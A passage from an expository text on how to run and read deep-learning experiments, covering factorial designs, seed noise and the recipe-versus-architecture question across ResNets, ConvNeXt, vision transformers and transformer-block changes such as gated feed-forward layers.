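From the top-left score of 79.7%, lowering weight decay alone lowers the score by 1.0 point, and adding the other methods alone raises it by 2.5. If the effects added up, the combination would score 79.7 − 1.0 + 2.5 = 81.2%. It scores 82.7%, so the interaction is 1.5 points. Equivalently, the effect of lowering weight decay differs by 1.5 points between the two rows: +0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5.

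Bello and colleagues explain that a network needs less weight decay when it also uses several other forms of regularisation. The same pattern appears in ResNet-200, a deeper version, with a slightly different set of methods and an interaction of 1.0 point.

When changes interact, the gain credited to each one also depends on their order. Going from the top left to the bottom right gains 3.0 points in total. If the experimenter lowers weight decay first, that step appears to lose 1.0 point and the other methods appear to gain 4.0. In the opposite order, the other methods gain 2.5 and lower weight decay gains 0.5. Many papers add improvements one after another and report the gain at each step, but those gains could differ in another order. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the average effect of lowering weight decay across the two rows is −0.25 points, even though lowering it gains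 0.5 in a network with modern regularisation.

### Factorial designs

The weight-decay table is a small factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of the chosen settings. A full design with k factors at two levels each has 2^k combinations, so five factors require 32. Every run helps estimate every factor's average effect, because each estimate compares the 16 combinations at one level of the factor with the 16 at the other. Changing one factor at a time from a single starting point takes only six combinations, but each estimate then rests on one comparison, and the experiment can't detect interactions between factors.

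A fractional design saves runs by testing a chosen subset of the possible combinations of factor levels. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) studied five factors in small language models with 16 combinations instead of 32. With each factor's low level coded as −1 and its high level as +1, the first four factors, A to D, take all 16 combinations, and the fifth, E, is set to A × B × C × D. The drawback is that some effects are aliased, meaning they cannot be told apart. Here, the effect of E is aliased with the four-way interaction of the other factors, and each two-way interaction with one three-way interaction. Four-way interactions are usually small, so the design works well for average effects. For interactions, Chavarro Polania ran a separate experiment with the batch size held fixed.

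The models trained for 2, 5 or 10 minutes. The table shows how much the higher level of each factor changed the error in bits per byte, a form of prediction loss that does not depend on the tokenizer. A positive number means the higher level made the model worse.

| Factor (low and high level) | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (6, 8 layers) | +0.111 | +0.057 | +0.018 |
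| Width relative to depth (48, 72) | +0.111 | +0.044 | +0.006 |
| Learning rate (0.03, 0.05) | −0.060 | −0.017 | −0.005 |
| Batch size (262,144, 524,288 tokens) | +0.185 | +0.082 | +0.035 |
| Share of training spent lowering the learning rate (0.25, 0.50) | +0.045 | +0.005 | −0.001 |

Larger models look bad here mainly because of the time limit. A larger model processes fewer tokens in two minutes, and doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of updates. Both disadvantages shrink with longer training. A model with 50.3 million weights trailed two models with 39.8 million at 10 minutes but had beaten both by 60 minutes. A ranking that is reliable for short runs can therefore be wrong for long ones.

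Matching by time also makes the result depend on the machine. One of four selected configurations came last on the original computer at both 10 and 60 minutes, but second at both times on a computer with a different GPU and operating system.

Finding a good configuration is easier than explaining why it works. Random search, with 16 runs per attempt, matched or beat the best result of the original 16-run screen in three of five attempts. The best configuration from each attempt had few layers and small batches, but the search gave no estimate of how much either choice contributed.

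### Noise from random seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually end with different scores. The spread of those scores is the noise floor, and a difference between architectures means little if it is smaller than that. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds under one recipe. Accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range from 79.50% to 79.98%. The seed used for their published weights scored 0.13 points above average. A different seed scored best on a second test set, which suggests that much of a "good" seed's advantage is luck with particular test images.

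If each run has a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Two identical networks will differ by more than 0.28 points in about one of every twenty comparisons. ResNet-50's 0.3-point lead over DeiT-S under the ResNet recipe is close to that limit, while its 1.2-point deficit under the other recipe is far beyond it. As a rule of thumb, detecting a true difference d with 80% probability takes about 16σ²/d² runs of each network, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. For a difference of 0.1 points, that means 16 runs of each, and one run with this recipe took 55 hours on four GPUs. Interactions are noisier because they combine four averages. With two runs in each cell and the same σ, the weight-decay interaction would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is far smaller than the measured 1.5 points.

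In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard looked for extreme scores by training a small ResNet with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The scores ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. Longer training, tested with 500 seeds, raised the average but barely narrowed the spread. On ImageNet, the much larger dataset behind the ResNet-50 results, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points. This probably understates the variation between seeds, because every run of a given network started from the same pretrained weights, except in the last layer.

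Picard argues that researchers select random seeds without meaning to. Every small adjustment to a model also changes its random numbers, so a team that tries many variants and keeps the best has in effect searched for a lucky seed. Peer review may strengthen the effect by favouring high scores. Picard does not show how many published results are inflated as a result. Reporting an average over several seeds largely prevents the problem.

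Repeated runs need different seeds. In the separate interaction experiment, Chavarro Polania repeated runs with one fixed seed. At 10 minutes, the effect of the learning-rate schedule was −0.0028, with a 95% interval from −0.0041 to −0.0015, which looks like a real effect. With five independent seeds in the main design, the estimate was −0.0013, and the interval from −0.0052 to +0.0026 included zero. Repeating one seed leaves out the variation from starting weights and data order, so the interval is too narrow.

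Testing many factors creates another source of false findings. If none of 20 factors has any effect, 20 independent tests still have a 64% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every result up to that rank. In Chavarro Polania's five tests at 10 minutes, the third smallest p-value was 0.003, for width, and the fourth was 0.022, for learning rate. The fourth threshold is 0.04, so the learning rate passes. The schedule, with a p-value of 0.50, does not.

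### When the same seed gives different starting weights

A shared seed is an imperfect control when architectures differ, because it may not give them the same starting weights. In their work on BabyLM, Yang and colleagues tested whether removing the position-related terms from a model's attention changed the benefit of training on short restatements of a text instead of exact repetitions. The two architectures had 140 blocks of weights in common, but 53 of those blocks started with different values despite the shared seed.

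The first estimate of the interaction between architecture and data was −0.69. After the researchers copied the shared starting weights from one model to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with an interval that included zero, so the apparent interaction disappeared. The simpler architecture still scored lower overall, which supports the finding that the position terms help.

Different starting weights add noise to a comparison but don't bias it, because their effects cancel out when averaged over enough seeds. With only a few runs, that noise can lead to a wrong conclusion. Giving the networks the same starting values for the weights they share removes one source of noise, but confirming an effect that depends on a particular set of starting weights would still require more seeds.

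### Learning from existing models

All of these methods require training new networks. Researchers can use less computation by using regression to look for patterns among models that others have already trained. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open language models from 2019 to 2024, each with between 11 million and 110 billion weights. They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens, architectural details and mix of training data. Where developers had not published the data, the researchers had the model generate thousands of texts from an empty prompt and used the types of text it produced as clues to what it was trained on.

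They then predicted benchmark scores with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. To test the predictions, they divided the models into three groups and predicted each group's scores from the other two. One version of the predictor used only the number of weights and training tokens. The other started with those two features and added more, one at a time, until the error stopped falling.

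The extra features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28%. The largest improvement was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the error fell from 9.5 percentage points to 6.9. Size and training length evidently don't fully explain performance. But an error of 6.9 points is far larger than most differences between architectures, and the improvement may be somewhat overstated if the researchers chose the features using the same 92 models. They repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds, but this reshuffled those models without adding new ones.

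The larger difficulty is identifying causes, because developers do not choose designs at random. A newer model tends to have a newer normalisation method, a newer position encoding and better-filtered data together. Each of these is a confound for the others, meaning that it could explain a result attributed to one of them. Suppose that a design has no effect, but the models using it have better data, which raises their scores by 3 points on average. If the regression does not include data quality, it will estimate the design's effect as 3 points. If it does include data quality, but the design and better data almost always occur together, there will be too few exceptions to separate their effects.

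After correcting for a form of publication bias, Liu and colleagues found that grouped-query attention was associated with an accuracy gain of about 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, with wide uncertainty. Meta adopted it for efficiency, so the gain more likely comes from the newer data and training recipes of the models that use it.

The researchers conclude that architectural choices unrelated to size have only modest effects. This conclusion covers a narrow range of designs, since they excluded mixtures of experts and every model that was not a transformer. They also recorded little about optimisation. They describe their analysis as observational and say that causal claims need experiments. They ran such experiments for two of their findings about training data, using models with 460 million weights, and largely confirmed the predictions, but they ran none for the architectural findings.

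## Architecture and training recipe in image recognition

Convolutional networks led image recognition for most of the 2010s, until vision transformers began to overtake them in 2020. A new architecture usually came with a new training recipe, and papers often compared it with scores that older networks had reached under older recipes. Even so, researchers often credited new records to the architecture. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups retrained the older networks with modern recipes to see how much of the gap would remain.

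### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3, across an image. Each filter produces one number at every position, and the numbers from one filter form a channel. The network shrinks the image in stages, so later filters respond to larger areas. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

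A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, even in the first layer. Doubling the image's height and width produces four times as many patches and 16 times as many comparisons between them, so some later designs limit attention to local windows. Swin, a well-known example, also shrinks the image in stages, as convolutional networks do.

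Vision transformers start with weaker assumptions about images, so they must learn more from data. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes the original experiments, in which the transformers overtook ResNets only as the pretraining dataset grew. Many researchers concluded that transformers were the better choice for large datasets.

Most of the comparisons that followed use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 test photographs. Accuracy is the share of test photographs for which the network's top prediction is correct.

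### Retraining ResNets

Bello and colleagues started with ResNet-200, a 200-layer network, and added ten changes one after another. The first eight affect only training, and the last two affect the architecture. Each accuracy they report is an average of two runs.

| Change, in the order added | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, 90 epochs | 79.0% | |
| Learning rate that falls smoothly, not in steps | 79.3% | +0.3 |
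| 350 epochs | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the weights over training steps | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training) | 80.6% | +0.2 |
| RandAugment | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout before the final layer | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Lower weight decay | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Squeeze-and-Excitation (rescaling channels using averages over the image) | 82.9% | +0.7 |
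| ResNet-D (changes to the opening layers and those that shrink the image) | 83.4% | +0.5 |

The training changes account for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, or 73%, which Bello and colleagues round to three quarters. That share depends on the order in which the changes were added, because they tested the two architectural changes only on a network that already used the new recipe. Testing the opposite order would require training the new architecture with the original recipe. If the architectural changes gained 2.0 points there instead of 1.2, the share credited to training would fall to 55%.

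Results from Wightman and colleagues suggest that the effect of an architectural change could depend on the training recipe. They trained ResNet-50 with and without Squeeze-and-Excitation under three recipes. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation raised accuracy by 0.3 points under the 300-epoch recipe, but lowered it by 0.4 under the 600-epoch recipe and by 1.1 under the 100-epoch recipe. All three recipes were designed for the plain ResNet-50, which may have put the modified network at a disadvantage.

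The individual training steps have the same problem. Longer training lowered accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted, and Bello and colleagues report that it became useful only once they had added regularisation. The table therefore shows longer training as a loss, and some of the gains it lists for later steps may have depended on the longer training. Dropout also appears harmful only because Bello and colleagues had not yet lowered weight decay.

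The share also depends on which changes are tested. Bello and colleagues added eight training changes and only two small architectural ones, both in common use since 2018. Their result is good evidence that better training can improve an old network a lot, but a different set of changes could easily have produced a different share. With better rules for choosing depth, width and image size as well, their ResNets were about as accurate as EfficientNets, a newer family of convolutional networks, and 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's TPU chips. Bello and colleagues trained these ResNets with nearly the same recipe as the EfficientNets.

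Wightman and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1%, the score of a widely used set of published weights, to 80.4% without changing its architecture. Their 100-epoch recipe reached 78.1%, so nearly half of the gain required only ten more epochs than the older recipe's 90. The rest came with training for 600 epochs, which also allowed stronger regularisation.

Retraining also changed the ranking of older networks. SENet-154, a large network that uses Squeeze-and-Excitation, had a published score of 81.3%, 3.0 points above the earlier ResNet-152. Under the 600-epoch recipe, SENet-154 scored 81.7% and ResNet-152 scored 82.0%. Some networks scored lower with this recipe than in their published results. EfficientNet-B4 fell from 82.9% to 81.6%, and the vision transformer ViT-B fell from 81.8% to 80.4%.

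The choice of test images can change a ranking too. On the usual photographs, ResNet-50 was more accurate than the transformer DeiT-S when both were trained with the ResNet recipe, and less accurate when both were trained with the DeiT-S recipe. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 photographs, DeiT-S led under both recipes, by 68.1% to 67.9% with the ResNet recipe and by 69.2% to 67.9% with its own. The 0.2-point lead under the ResNet recipe is well within the variation between random seeds.

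### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, tested a longer list of architectural changes. They first trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to Swin's, then changed its design step by step to resemble Swin without adding attention. They kept the recipe fixed during these design changes and averaged each accuracy over three seeds.

| Change, in the order added | Accuracy | Difference |
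|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its older recipe | 76.1% | |
| Modern recipe, 300 epochs | 78.8% | +2.7 |
| More of the blocks in the third stage | 79.4% | +0.6 |
| Cutting the image into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5% | +0.1 |
| A separate filter for each channel, and more channels | 80.5% | +1.0 |
| Blocks that are wider in the middle than at the ends | 80.6% | +0.1 |
| Filtering moved to the start of each block | 79.9% | −0.7 |
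| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% | +0.7 |
| GELU activation instead of ReLU | 80.6% | 0.0 |
| One activation function per block | 81.3% | +0.7 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | 81.4% | +0.1 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | 81.5% | +0.1 |
| Separate layers for shrinking the image | 82.0% | +0.5 |

The training recipe accounts for 2.7 of the 5.9 points in the finished network, ConvNeXt, or 46%, compared with 73% for ResNet-200. The two figures are compatible because each applies to a particular list of changes. The order of the changes matters here too. Moving the filters looks like a mistake on its own, but it cut the arithmetic from 4.6 to 4.1 billion operations per image, which allowed for larger filters.

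The 46% may also understate how much training can contribute, since the recipe was designed for transformers. Wightman and colleagues got 79.8% from ResNet-50 in 300 epochs with their own recipe. From that baseline, the design changes would add 2.2 points instead of 3.2, unless ConvNeXt also improved with further tuning. Nobody knows the exact split, but both the recipe and the design evidently matter.

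Attention does not seem to be the most important part of the design. The smallest version of Swin scores 81.3%, while ConvNeXt scores 82.1% with about the same number of weights and operations. In larger versions, ConvNeXt's lead shrinks to 0.1 to 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt that keep the image at one resolution throughout, as the original vision transformer does. At three sizes, these scored within 0.2 points of published results for transformers. The plain ResNet-50 scored more than three points below ConvNeXt under the same recipe, so the accuracy gap between two convolutional networks can be larger than the gap between a good one and a transformer.

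### Pretraining on billions of images

Transformers might still have pulled ahead with much more data. ConvNeXt kept a small lead over Swin after pretraining on 14 million images, but the strongest vision transformers had trained on billions. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility by pretraining NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on JFT-4B, a Google dataset of about 4 billion labelled images.

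"ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale" reports experiments with networks of varying depth, width and training length, using between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours and a learning rate tuned for each training length. Loss fell along a roughly straight line against compute on logarithmic axes, as it does for language models. After further training on ImageNet, the largest network reached 90.3% accuracy, or 90.4% with additional augmentation.

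Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from earlier papers rather than training the models themselves. Those models had been pretrained on a different version of the dataset, JFT-3B, with different recipes. The team estimated the transformers' computing time on TPU-v4 chips by measuring how fast the models' original code ran on those chips.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core hours |
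|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 90.3% | About 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | About 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | About 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | About 280,000 |

The small differences in TPU hours should not count for much, because Google had optimised NFNets for TPU-v4, and which design needs fewer hours depends on the chip. On the older TPU-v3, Smith and colleagues estimate that NFNet-F7+ would need about 250,000 hours (the paper prints "250", evidently meaning thousands), while ViT-g/14 needed 210,000 and SoViT-400m/14 needed 230,000.

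Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients through its layers stably. Their evidence undermines the claim that convolutional networks cannot compete at this scale. It is weaker evidence that these networks perform exactly as well as their competitors, since the data and training recipes differed.

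### Robustness under matched training

By 2021, researchers had also reported that transformers coped better than convolutional networks with altered or unusual images. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that some of these comparisons set ResNet-50 against a transformer with more than three times as many weights, and that the training recipes differed too. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. After 100 epochs of training each, ResNet-50 scored 76.9% and DeiT-S scored 76.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

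One claimed advantage of transformers was resistance to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. At a standard attack strength, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both got every image wrong. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training examples, raised accuracy to 35.5% for DeiT-S but only 26.4% for ResNet-50. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU in ResNet-50, it also reached 35.5%. They describe this as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but the activation function is part of the architecture, so a small design change removed the advantage, not matched training. Using the transformer's optimiser and augmentation made adversarial training of ResNet-50 unstable.

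The training recipe did explain the transformer's advantage against patch attacks, which cover small areas of an image with misleading textures. DeiT-S initially scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 19.7%. ResNet-50 rose to 49.1% with CutMix augmentation, which pastes part of one training image into another, and to 52.4% when RandAugment was added.

Transformers kept their advantage on images unlike the training photographs. Even with the best recipe Bai and colleagues found for it, ResNet-50 scored 6.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, while DeiT-S scored 12.2%. DeiT-S also did better on corrupted images and on images with altered textures. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs did not close the gap. Longer training and a bigger ResNet narrowed it considerably. After 300 epochs, ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights as DeiT-S, scored 17.6% on ImageNet-A,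 and DeiT-S scored 19.2%.

Bai and colleagues credited the remaining advantage to attention-based designs. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, found that convolutional networks could match it without attention. They trained every network with the same 300-epoch recipe and borrowed other features of transformers by cutting the image into patches, using larger filters, and removing activation and normalisation layers. Their best network scored 18.6% on images with altered textures, compared with 16.2% for DeiT-S, and 33.0% on sketches, compared with 29.1%. The two performed about equally on corrupted images.

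In one network, patches of 16 × 16 pixels raised accuracy on images with altered textures from 10.6% to 17.0%, but lowered it on ordinary photographs from 79.7% to 78.5%. With the training recipe fixed, a change in architecture can therefore improve robustness even when it lowers ordinary accuracy. The comparison probably overstates the final network's robustness a little, because Wang and colleagues used the same robustness tests to choose among designs. They also did not test on ImageNet-A. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) likewise found no clear winner between ConvNeXt and leading transformers. Both had weaknesses such as relying too much on texture and background.

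### Rankings on other datasets

The architecture that performs best on ImageNet may not be the best for other datasets. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, trained 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The networks required similar amounts of computation but differed in the depth, width and internal structure of each stage.

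The rankings were compared using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two datasets rank the networks in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

| Dataset | Correlation with the ImageNet ranking |
|---|---|
| Insect species | 0.967 |
| Skin lesions | 0.517 |
| Coral reefs | 0.476 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 0.476 |
| Cracks in concrete | 0.001 |
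| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | −0.104 |
| Natural scenes | −0.380 |
| Power lines | −0.436 |

The result for concrete means little, because nearly every network got almost every image right. The negative correlations for power lines and natural scenes are more informative. Networks that did well on ImageNet tended to do worse than average on these two datasets. The best networks on them were shallow, while the best on ImageNet had at least ten blocks.

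The number of classes is part of the reason. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two classes, the ranking of the networks became almost unrelated to the original one. When they compared each of the other datasets with a version of ImageNet that had a similar number of classes, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51, and the correlation for power lines rose from −0.436 to 0.294.

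These networks were small, and their recipe was basic, with only flipping and cropping for augmentation and ten epochs on ImageNet. Deeper networks often need more regularisation, especially on small datasets, so separate tuning might have reduced the disagreements. The experiment shows that, with a fixed recipe, one architecture's advantage over another can depend on the dataset, but it doesn't show how much of that dependence would remain with better recipes.

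People often download pretrained networks and adapt them to a new dataset, which adds another confound. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) points out that adapting every network with the same recipe does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the downloaded weights also reflect each network's earlier data and training. It therefore treats each architecture and its pretrained weights as one unit.

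### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Automated architecture searches have the same difficulty, because they often change the recipe too. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model propose networks together with recipes, then used a conventional search algorithm to improve the best design. They separated the two sources of improvement on six tasks, some involving images and others signals or physical simulations.

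In one experiment, the language model tuned only the training recipe for the first architecture it had proposed, with a budget of 160 trials. This reduced the error on all six tasks. Searching over architecture and recipe together, with the same budget, gave much lower errors on five. On CIFARTile, a puzzle made from small pictures, tuning the recipe cut the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while the joint search cut it to 11.2%. Because the joint search also tuned the recipe, not all of that difference is due to architecture. The starting architecture was also an untested first attempt, which left a lot of room for improvement.

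In the other experiment, they retrained their final architectures with the training recipe of einspace, an earlier search method. The table shows the test errors in percent.

| Task | einspace | New architecture, einspace's recipe | New architecture and recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 66.4 | 58.8 | 38.7 |
| CIFARTile | 37.2 | 18.0 | 8.5 |
| Results of chess games | 38.1 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
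| Identifying languages | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 6.4 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Fluid flow | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that architecture accounts for much of their gain over einspace, since their networks still win on four of the six tasks when trained with einspace's recipe. But in the table, architecture's share of the gain varies by task. It is about two thirds on CIFARTile and all of it for chess, but only about a quarter for spherical images. For fluid flow, the new network wins only with its own recipe, which trains for 1,000 epochs instead of 200. These figures come from single runs. On the spherical images, ten repetitions of the whole search averaged 45.2% error, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, so the reported 38.7% was a lucky result.

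Architecture probably matters more on some of these tasks than on ImageNet because nobody has spent a decade refining networks for them. On ImageNet, even the 2015 ResNet-50 was a good starting point.

*nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained convolutional networks and transformers on three-dimensional medical scans by hiding parts of each scan and training the network to reconstruct them. The two kinds of network had different strengths on local and global tasks. Larger models and more compute brought strong gains for the transformers but only limited gains for the convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues saw no such limit with NFNets, but they used labelled photographs, so the data or the pretraining task may explain the different results.

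*Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) compares networks that estimate from an image how easily fluid flows through a material. With the same training techniques, the convolutional networks learned faster and the transformers needed much longer training to become accurate, so a comparison stopped early would have favoured convolution. The ResNets' accuracy fluctuated during training, and the paper suggests that the shared learning-rate schedule may not have suited them.

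Design choices within the transformer family also matter. *ViT-5* (2026) presents an updated vision transformer and compares it with combinations of components from existing vision and language models. On ImageNet, those combinations scored between 0.31 and just over 1.15 points lower. These gaps are similar in size to the larger single steps from ResNet to ConvNeXt.

Architecture had a smaller role in the broadest recent comparison. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 1,038 vision models from 13 architecture families on recognising objects from broken outlines. They had trained about half of the models themselves. Performance had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of training images and 0.33 with the amount of computation per image. In a regression that included architecture, data and computation, architecture had the weakest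 average effect.

Lonnqvist and colleagues measured these effects with t-values, which divide each estimated effect by its uncertainty. A family with few models can have a low t-value even if its effect is large, and the families ranged in size from 11 to 257 models. The result is therefore good evidence that data matters a great deal for this task, but weaker evidence that architecture matters little.

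## Activation functions and other changes inside the transformer

When Liu, Mao and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt, replacing ReLU with GELU left accuracy unchanged. Language-model researchers have tried the same swap and dozens of other changes to the transformer block. Under controlled conditions, most made little difference or made the model worse. Gated feed-forward layers are the best-supported exception. Canon layers showed a clear benefit only when models were trained on far more text than most comparisons use.

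### Activation functions and gating

An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by one matrix, applies an activation function to every result and multiplies by a second matrix. These are the common choices of function:

| Function | Formula | At x = −1 | At x = 1 | At x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.16 | 0.84 | 3.00 |
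| SiLU, also called Swish | x / (1 + e^(−x)) | −0.27 | 0.73 | 2.86 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, x)² | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x. GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU that let small negative values through. Squared ReLU still turns every negative number into zero but grows faster on the positive side.

SwiGLU, the gated feed-forward layer in Llama, replaces the first matrix of the ordinary layer with two, W_gate and W_up, and computes its hidden values as SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x. Each hidden value is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. GeGLU is the same but uses GELU instead of SiLU.

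The extra matrix complicates comparisons between gated and ordinary layers. If the model's width is d and the layer's hidden width is h, an ordinary layer has 2dh weights and a gated one has 3dh. At the same hidden width, gating therefore adds 50% more weights and arithmetic to the layer, and any gain might come from its size. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) avoids this by cutting the hidden width of gated layers by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With d = 768, both kinds of layer then have about 4.7 million weights. An experimenter who replaces SwiGLU with squared ReLU has to widen the hidden layer by half to keep the number of weights the same.

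Shazeer trained each version to fill in missing passages of text. The ungated layers finished with nearly equal losses of 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.683 for SiLU. The gated layers GeGLU and SwiGLU reached 1.633 and 1.636. A gated layer with no activation function, which multiplies two linear projections, reached 1.648. The multiplication alone therefore produced about 0.029 of SwiGLU's 0.041 improvement over ReLU. Shazeer ran each full-length version only once, but repeated shorter runs had standard deviations of 0.010 or less, so the gain from gating is much larger than the variation between runs, unlike the differences among the ungated functions.

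Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still says the theoretical reasons are poorly understood. Developers adopted gating anyway. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), Google uses GeGLU in Gemma and SwiGLU in PaLM, and Llama also uses SwiGLU.

### More than 40 changes in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues, including Shazeer, ran a much broader test in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt more than 40 published changes in a single codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights and trained on about 34 billion tokens. They then trained each model further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and ran a separate translation experiment. With a few exceptions, they kept the training settings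 fixed and matched either the number of weights or the amount of arithmetic. The table shows some of their results; SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Change | Weights (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU) | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 | 71.66 |
| GELU | 223 | 3.58 | 1.838 | 75.79 |
| SwiGLU | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 | 76.00 |
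| GeGLU | 223 | 3.55 | 1.792 | 75.96 |
| RMSNorm | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 | 75.45 |
| Several softmaxes averaged in the output layer | 232 | 2.24 | 1.821 | 76.77 |
| Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 | 75.38 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automated search | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 | 73.67 |
| Transparent attention, with extra connections across encoder layers | 223 | 3.33 | 1.874 | 54.31 |
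| Universal Transformer, which repeats one block | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 | 70.13 |

Most changes to the transformer did not help. Those that did were usually minor, such as gating or RMSNorm, or made the model larger or slower. Other helpful changes, including the Switch Transformer, had been developed in the same codebase used to test them.

Narang and colleagues doubted that the failures came from an unusual codebase, since theirs had already produced leading results, or from unusual tasks, since theirs covered most common uses of the transformer. To check for coding errors, they wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all six confirmed that the code was correct, but the other half remained unconfirmed.

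Narang and colleagues also tested whether poor tuning explained the weak results by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, only two of which improved on the original settings. The better one lowered the model's loss in a short run from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. They argued that a useful change should not depend much on tuning, and concluded that changes to the transformer often do not transfer between implementations and applications.

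That conclusion describes the pattern but does little to explain it. The tuning experiment is also less reassuring than it seems, because the search closed about 60% of the gap to the baseline. However, the successful configurations cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger, so they changed the model's design as well as its training.

The SuperGLUE scores also call for caution. GELU had the same final loss as ReLU but scored 4.1 points higher, while in Shazeer's very similar experiment the difference was only 0.2 points. The ReLU baseline may have scored low by chance, since a shallower version scored higher, at 73.55, despite a worse loss of 1.857. A low baseline would make many changes look helpful on this test. The evidence for gating is stronger, because gating lowered the loss in both experiments.

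### Nineteen changes at 1.2 billion weights

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran an updated version of this test on 19 changes, most of them newer. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion weights, SwiGLU layers and a context of 1,024 tokens. They trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, and the arithmetic per step differed by at most 0.13%. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. They then trained 3-billion-weight versions of some of the models.

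The baseline averaged 48.29% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. The table shows differences from the baseline in percentage points.

| Change | What it does | 1.2 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalises after feed-forward layers instead of before them | +0.67 | Diverged |
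| QK-Norm | Normalises queries and keys | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | Normalises before and after each layer | +0.51 | +0.99 |
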